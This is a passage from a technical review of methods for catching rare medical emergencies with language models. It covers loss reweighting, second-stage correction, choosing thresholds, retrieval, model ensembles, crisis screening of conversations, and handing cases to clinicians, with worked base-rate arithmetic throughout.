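In medicine, logit adjustment also implicitly assumes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a yes-or-no decision with $\tau = 1$, it flags every patient whose risk is above the base rate. If the base rate is 1%, the formula for referrals justifies this when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad. A disease isn't worse to miss because it is rarer, so a developer should set the offset from how bad each error actually is. Menon and colleagues note that their method allows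 this.

The method also assumes that cases of each class look the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out. Emergencies collected from surgical wards would violate this assumption. The frequencies in the formula may also be wrong, because a network can learn class frequencies that differ from those in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned frequencies from the average probability the network gives each class. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two photo collections.

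These corrections all require a fixed list of classes with known frequencies. A product that asks a language model to choose one of four urgency levels has such a list, but a chatbot that answers in free text does not.

### Focal loss for language models

Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, adapted focal loss to next-token prediction. They argue that ordinary focal loss misjudges difficulty when several next words are valid. After "I like playing", a good model might give "basketball" only 18%, because "football" and "golf" are also reasonable. Focal loss would treat "basketball" as a word the model had failed to learn. MiLe Loss measures difficulty by how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary:

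$$-\left(1+H\right)^{\gamma}\log p_{\text{correct}}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

$H$, the entropy, is zero when the model is certain and large when it considers many tokens plausible.

The researchers trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With five examples in the prompt, the largest model's average accuracy on eight common-sense tests rose from 58.7% to 59.7%. Its accuracy on trivia questions without examples rose from 17.1% to 20.6%, but its accuracy on a second set of factual questions, also without examples, did not improve. When they continued training to 200 billion tokens, the advantage on the common-sense tests grew from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

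Predictions improved for infrequent tokens and became very slightly worse for the most common ones. Because common tokens dominate the text, overall perplexity (the exponential of the average penalty) rose from 5.473 to 5.492. With a weaker setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, it instead fell from 5.473 to 5.467, so the method may do slightly more than improve predictions of rare tokens by worsening those of common ones. Su and colleagues caution that noisy text also produces high entropy, so the method could amplify errors in the training data.

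MiLe Loss would do little for a rare danger that the model is confident won't occur. If a sentence ends in "harmless" 99.9% of the time and "an emergency" 0.1% of the time, and we treat each ending as one token, the entropy $H$ is only about 0.008, so both endings get almost no extra weight. Ordinary focal loss would weight the emergency about a thousand times as heavily as the harmless ending, but it would distort the emergency's probability.

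Later work has tried other ways to help rare items, such as the Muon optimizer and the reweighted training in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

### A second model that checks for cardiac arrests

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and correct its predictions. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, tested this approach on cardiac arrests in hospital. They used 8,931 admissions from a public database of hospital records, and 205 of those admissions (2.3%) involved a cardiac arrest.

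First, a small open model with 8 billion parameters read a patient's notes, wrote out its reasoning and predicted whether the patient would have a cardiac arrest. The researchers gave it only notes written at least six hours before the arrest. For patients without an arrest, they chose a comparable cut-off time at random, so that the length of the record would not reveal the outcome. A simple classifier then used the notes and the reasoning to estimate whether the prediction was right. If the classifier was confident enough that a prediction was wrong, the system reversed the prediction.

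On 1,787 test admissions, precision (positive predictive value) rose from 3.7% to 4.4%, and sensitivity stayed at 42.5%. That means the system still detected 17 of about 40 arrests, while total alarms fell from roughly 460 to 390. This is a slight improvement, since cancelling the same number of alarms at random would have left about 14 detected arrests on average, three fewer.

An earlier version of the paper reported far larger gains, with precision rising from 0.8% to 70.2% and sensitivity from 42.5% to 88.5%. The higher figures were inconsistent with the 90.2% accuracy reported in the same version, because at a base rate of 2.3% they imply an accuracy of about 99%.

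Bulgakov and Turchin argue that the second stage turns a rare-event problem into a more balanced one, because right and wrong predictions are closer in number than patients with and without an arrest. But the imbalance reappears when one separates predictions of arrest from predictions of safety. The language model predicted that roughly 1,330 patients would be safe, and about 23 of them (1.7%) had an arrest. Finding those 23 is as much a rare-event problem as the original task, which may be why sensitivity did not improve.

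The researchers also compared several confidence thresholds and reported the best result, which tends to overstate a method's performance when there are few arrests. The method did not improve results on a second task, predicting which consumer complaints would end in a payment. Precision would probably be lower in an ordinary hospital. Bulgakov and Turchin cite registries that record 1.2 to 10 arrests per 1,000 admissions. At 5 per 1,000, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

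### Ten models screening for rare diseases

RareAlert estimates how likely a patient is to have any rare disease, using only what a doctor knows after a first visit. In *RareAlert*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 158,666 cases from published case reports and American hospital records, of which 38,737 (24%) were rare diseases. Ten language models each scored every patient's risk from 0 to 100 based on the patient's history and examination findings. The researchers trained a statistical program to combine the ten scores, then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to reproduce the combined score and the accompanying reasoning.

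| Method | Area under the detection curve |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the best of the ten models | 0.896 |
| Plain average of the ten scores | 0.909 |
| Best learned combination | 0.912 |
| RareAlert | 0.917 |

Unlike a change of threshold, this raised the curve. The rise was small, and just averaging the scores produced more than half of it. GPT-4.1 was the most influential of the ten models in 87% of cases. The final model did best when it trained on one language model's reasoning per case instead of several.

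Part of the last gain may also come from how Chen and colleagues built the collection. They searched the medical literature for rare diseases by name, so case reports may be overrepresented among the rare cases and hospital records among the others. A model trained on the collection could learn to recognize details typical of case reports. GPT-4.1 scored 0.896 without such training, so recognizing these details from training can't explain most of the performance.

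At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 77.8%, specificity 93.5% and positive predictive value 81.8%. These figures imply that about 27% of the test patients had a rare disease, slightly more than in the whole collection. A much smaller share of a doctor's first-visit patients would have one. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value at other base rates if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

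| Patients with a rare disease | Alarms per 10,000 patients | Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (test) | 2,597 | 81.8% |
| 5% | 1,007 | 38.6% |
| 1% | 721 | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 657 | 1.2% |

Chen and colleagues propose screening every patient at a first visit and say the high positive predictive value would limit unnecessary investigations. At a base rate of 1%, however, about nine in ten alarms would be false. That many false alarms could be acceptable if each led only to a second look at the notes, but probably not if it led to genetic testing. Specificity could also differ among ordinary patients, since the comparison cases came from hospitals and journals.

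### Choosing an alarm threshold

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Among 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, one point of sensitivity means one more event caught, and one point of specificity means 99 fewer false alarms. Maximizing the index therefore counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as logit adjustment does. At the 27% base rate in RareAlert's test, the ratio was only about 2.7.

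A developer can use the real costs instead. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the cost formula gives the threshold directly. Otherwise, the developer can take labelled cases that the model did not train on and calculate, for each possible threshold $t$,

$$\text{cost}(t) = C_M \times \text{misses}(t) + C_F \times \text{false alarms}(t).$$

The best threshold is the one whose errors do the least harm overall. If the cases include extra emergencies, the developer should first weight the cases to match how often emergencies really occur. The developer should then measure performance on a third set of cases, because the chosen threshold's result on the second set is partly luck. Bulgakov and Turchin recommend choosing the threshold on separate validation data, and found that no single value was best for all their tasks.

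No threshold can help if the model ranks emergencies no higher than harmless cases, just as better confidence scores could not lift selective answering above its ceiling. Even with a good ranking, the choice of threshold can be unstable when the data contain only a handful of emergencies. If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, a single emergency with an unusually low score can justify lowering the threshold enough to flag as many as 98 more harmless patients. Without that one emergency in the data, the developer would have chosen a quite different threshold.

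The uncertainty is easy to calculate when the goal is a fixed sensitivity. Suppose a developer has 40 emergencies, about as many as in the cardiac-arrest test, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among them, so the system catches 36 of them, or 90%. On average, 5/41 of new emergencies will score below that threshold, which gives a sensitivity of about 88%. But with 40 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. With 400 emergencies and the same target, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. A hospital that sees 20 such emergencies a year would need 20 years to collect 400, unless it pooled its records with other hospitals.

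## Trials of safeguards around the model

Many hospitals and companies use a model they cannot retrain. They can still choose its input, compare its answers with another model's, screen conversations with a separate program, or pass some cases to a person.

### Giving the model the relevant facts

A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains it. Developers therefore often add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this reduces dangerous errors. The researchers gave 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A radiologist had marked the options that could cause serious harm or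 delay if a doctor acted on them, and a model made a high-risk error if it wrongly chose one of these.

Each model answered every question under six conditions. The searches used Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The last column of the table counts dangerous errors that a model made consistently when asked the same question several times.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Consistent dangerous errors |
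|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's short explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Giving models the radiologist's explanation cut high-risk errors by more than three-quarters. But the radiologist wrote it knowing the correct answer, and it sometimes nearly stated that answer. In a question about narrowed leg arteries, the correct option was that patients normally take two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, and the explanation said that guidelines recommend them. This condition therefore shows how well models use the right evidence once somebody has found it, and Wind and colleagues treat it as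 an upper limit.

A single search achieved about a quarter of that reduction. The multi-step search gave higher accuracy but slightly more high-risk errors. It also produced as many consistent dangerous errors as giving the model only the question. Filling the prompt with retrieved text barely changed accuracy and made answers take 50% longer.

Despite the paper's title, safety and accuracy mostly moved together. High-risk errors fell roughly in proportion to all errors, making up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition. The absolute rates of high-risk errors are also uncertain, because two radiologists often disagreed about which options were high-risk. The first rated 33% of the options high-risk and the second 69%, and they agreed on only 60% of the options.

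Results for individual questions may explain why the multi-step search did so little for safety. The search produced one report per question, and every model received the same report, so each report could correct or mislead many models at once. On one question about a chest emergency, the share of models making a high-risk error rose from 24% without the report to 82% with it. On another, about the head and neck, the share fell from 62% to zero.

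### Retrieval for emergency triage

Retrieval may help more when the missing information is local. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system that looks up Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar patients among 3,000 past visits before it assigns one of five levels of urgency. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 on the records of 236 emergency patients, using senior nurses' decisions as the correct levels. Accuracy rose from 54% without retrieval to 80% with it.

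Wong and Wong also grouped the levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. On this scale, over-triage fell from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%. Under-triage fell from four patients to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The published figures imply that the model under-triaged different kinds of patients with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, it recognized all 46 patients who needed immediate care but rated four urgent patients non-urgent. With retrieval, it rated no urgent patients non-urgent but missed three of the 46 who needed immediate care. Urgent patients at this hospital typically wait about half an hour and non-urgent patients about four hours, so it isn't obvious which set of errors is worse.

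Three patients are too few to show that retrieval made the system less sensitive to the most serious cases. It could plausibly have this effect, because only 7% of the 3,000 past patients were immediate cases, and the retrieved examples could therefore bias the model towards less urgent levels. Consistent with this, a version that retrieved only the guidelines did best on the most critical level, while past cases helped most in the middle of the scale.

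### Models that fail together

Another safeguard is to ask several models and trust the answer if they agree. Wind and colleagues tested groups of three. One group combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which individually answered about 80%, 83% and 88% of the questions correctly without added evidence. If their errors were independent, the chances that all three would be wrong or all three right would be

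$$0.20 \times 0.17 \times 0.12 \approx 0.4\%, \qquad 0.80 \times 0.83 \times 0.88 \approx 58\%.$$

At most 0.7% of their unanimous answers would then be wrong. In fact, all three chose the same wrong option on 7.0% of the questions. They can't all have been right on more than 80%, the score of the weakest model, so the share of their unanimous answers that were wrong was at least

$$\frac{7.0}{7.0 + 80} \approx 8\%.$$

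A doctor who assumed independence would think the risk was below 1 in 140 when it was about 1 in 12.

The same reasoning applies to emergencies. Suppose each of three chatbots misses 10% of them. If the misses were independent, all three would miss 1 emergency in 1,000. If half of each chatbot's misses were on emergencies that fool all three, all three would miss about 50 in 1,000.

Some of the shared errors in such tests may come from faults in the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and reports that in six of them the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Wind and colleagues' hardest question, which all 34 models got wrong, is worth checking for the same faults, because 65% of the models still made a high-risk error after reading the explanation of the official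 answer.

But faulty questions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Shared training data could cause this, but so could some wrong options being more plausible than others.

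Recent commercial products also fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven of them, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases that doctors had chosen for their difficulty, mostly orthopaedic cases with X-rays. All seven products failed on the same 11 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, all seven would have failed on about six cases. Shared failures are likely to be more common in cases chosen for difficulty than in ordinary practice.

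Combining models can still improve on the average model, but it may not improve on the best one. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that groups of models that discussed each case were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their members were on average. Wind and colleagues' voting groups, however, were on average slightly less accurate than their best members and made slightly more high-risk errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

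For rare dangers, a majority vote also discards useful warnings. A system could instead raise an alarm if any model does. In the invented example above, this would catch about 95% of emergencies instead of 90%. But if each model wrongly sent 5% of harmless patients to hospital, and these errors were independent, the combined system would wrongly send 14%.

### Screening conversations for signs of crisis

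A company can also run a separate program that looks only for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At such low base rates, even a very good screen raises mostly false alarms. The sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99% used in the table are invented.

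| Per million weekly users | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 1,500 | 700 |
| Correct alarms | 1,425 | 665 |
| Missed users | 75 | 35 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 9,993 |
| Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms | 12.5% | 6.2% |

For half of the suicide alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.86%.

Whether seven false alarms for each correct one are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it does little harm, but human review is much more expensive. With 100 million weekly users, this screen would raise about 1.14 million suicide alarms a week, and reviewing each for five minutes would take roughly 2,400 full-time reviewers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described human review for users who planned to harm others and said it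 was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms for a screen to be useful, but it does not publish its system's sensitivity or positive predictive value. This also makes the 0.15% figure hard to interpret. A screen with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were suicidal, so OpenAI must have used a much more specific method or corrected its count. The figure also excludes people who gave no explicit sign, the group critics of language models worry about most.

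OpenAI's published results mainly concern ChatGPT's replies. The company estimated that after it updated its default model in October 2025, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often. It gave no starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In difficult self-harm conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across all the topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

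Some of the largest gains came from tests that favoured the new model. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93%, and the score for suicidal intent rose from 87% to 93%. Language models graded the replies. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall but failed on different cases would also have scored higher. Because the update retrained the model, these results are little evidence of what a separate screen adds.

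### Notes that carry a warning forward

A model can also miss an earlier danger sign when a conversation grows long or the user starts a new one. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that its screening programs sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a response to the first problem. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

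Bayes' rule shows why this could help. After one alarm from the invented suicide screen, a user's risk is 12.5%. A second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95% divided by 1%, or 95, so if it were independent of the first, it would raise the risk to 93%. But a novelist who writes about suicide could set off both alarms for the same harmless reason, so the real increase would be smaller.

In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the rate of safe replies rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. Within single long conversations, where OpenAI had also changed how it trained ChatGPT to use earlier context, the gains were 50% and 16%. OpenAI again reports no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

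In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. It did not report how often the system wrote a note about someone who was not at risk, how often it missed someone who was, or whether the notes reduced harm to users. Averages can also hide erratic behaviour like that seen in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner.

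### Fixed rules and follow-up questions

Developers can add rules that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as "send anyone with back pain who cannot pass urine to hospital". Reluctant patients argued chatbots out of their advice in the sleep apnoea test, but they could not change a fixed rule this way.

However, a rule catches only patients who have the sign it checks for. Among 100,000 people with back pain, a rule based on lost bladder or bowel function would catch at most 27 of the 100 emergencies, because most patients with cauda equina syndrome do not have that sign when they first seek help. If 1% (an invented figure) of the harmless cases also had bladder or bowel trouble, the rule would raise 999 false alarms.

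Follow-up questions can reveal signs that patients have not mentioned. If only half of those 27 patients mentioned their bladder trouble unprompted, asking everyone about it could roughly double the number caught. It would not help the other 73, and it would also uncover bladder trouble in more patients whose condition is harmless. Asking about milder signs could catch more emergencies, but it would probably also raise many more false alarms.

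The benefit of a rule also depends on whether it catches emergencies the model would miss. Rules usually cover the best-known signs, and ChatGPT Health already recognized textbook emergencies. A developer should therefore count the additional emergencies a rule catches and the additional false alarms it raises.

The closest evidence from patients comes from the studies of older, rule-based triage tools that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed. Those studies tested complete tools, so they do not show what a danger-sign rule would add to a chatbot. Wong and Wong's result for guidelines gives some indirect support for using explicit criteria in the most critical cases, although a language model still chose and interpreted the guidelines in their system.

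### Passing the case to a person

A system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor needs a way to recognize them. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small open model answer medical exam questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level exam, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

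To find such errors, they retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across their tests, the model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its correct ones. The challenge therefore helps distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. If 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones changed, the system would flag 20 wrong answers and 26 correct ones among the 746.

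One rule combined this test with a check on whether the model's eight explanations agreed. Under this rule, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. At those rates, it would refer about 330 of the 746 questions to a clinician, and the model would have been right on roughly four-fifths of those it referred. The method's statistical guarantee here was only that the error rate would be below 15%, and the unfiltered answers already met that limit, with an error rate of 13.4%.

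The doctor who receives a referral may not be an independent check on the model. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that models trained on medical text may absorb the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. It recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap.

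Alerts also fail when people do not act on them, as often happened in the Kenyan trial. The share of emergencies that get a response is the system's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its correct alerts that staff act on. In an invented example, one screen catches 95% of emergencies but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only 60% of its correct alerts, so 57% of emergencies get a response. Another screen catches only 80%, but staff act on 90% of its correct alerts, so 72% get a response. A hospital should therefore not choose the most sensitive screen without measuring how its staff respond.

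Wong and Wong propose an arrangement that could reduce both problems. A nurse would assess the patient first, without seeing the model's answer. The system would alert a senior nurse only if it found a safety-relevant disagreement, such as possible under-triage. They have not tested this with patients, and they warn that staff could still tire of the alerts or rely on them too much. They recommend running the system in the background first, which would let a hospital count the alerts before staff had to respond to them.
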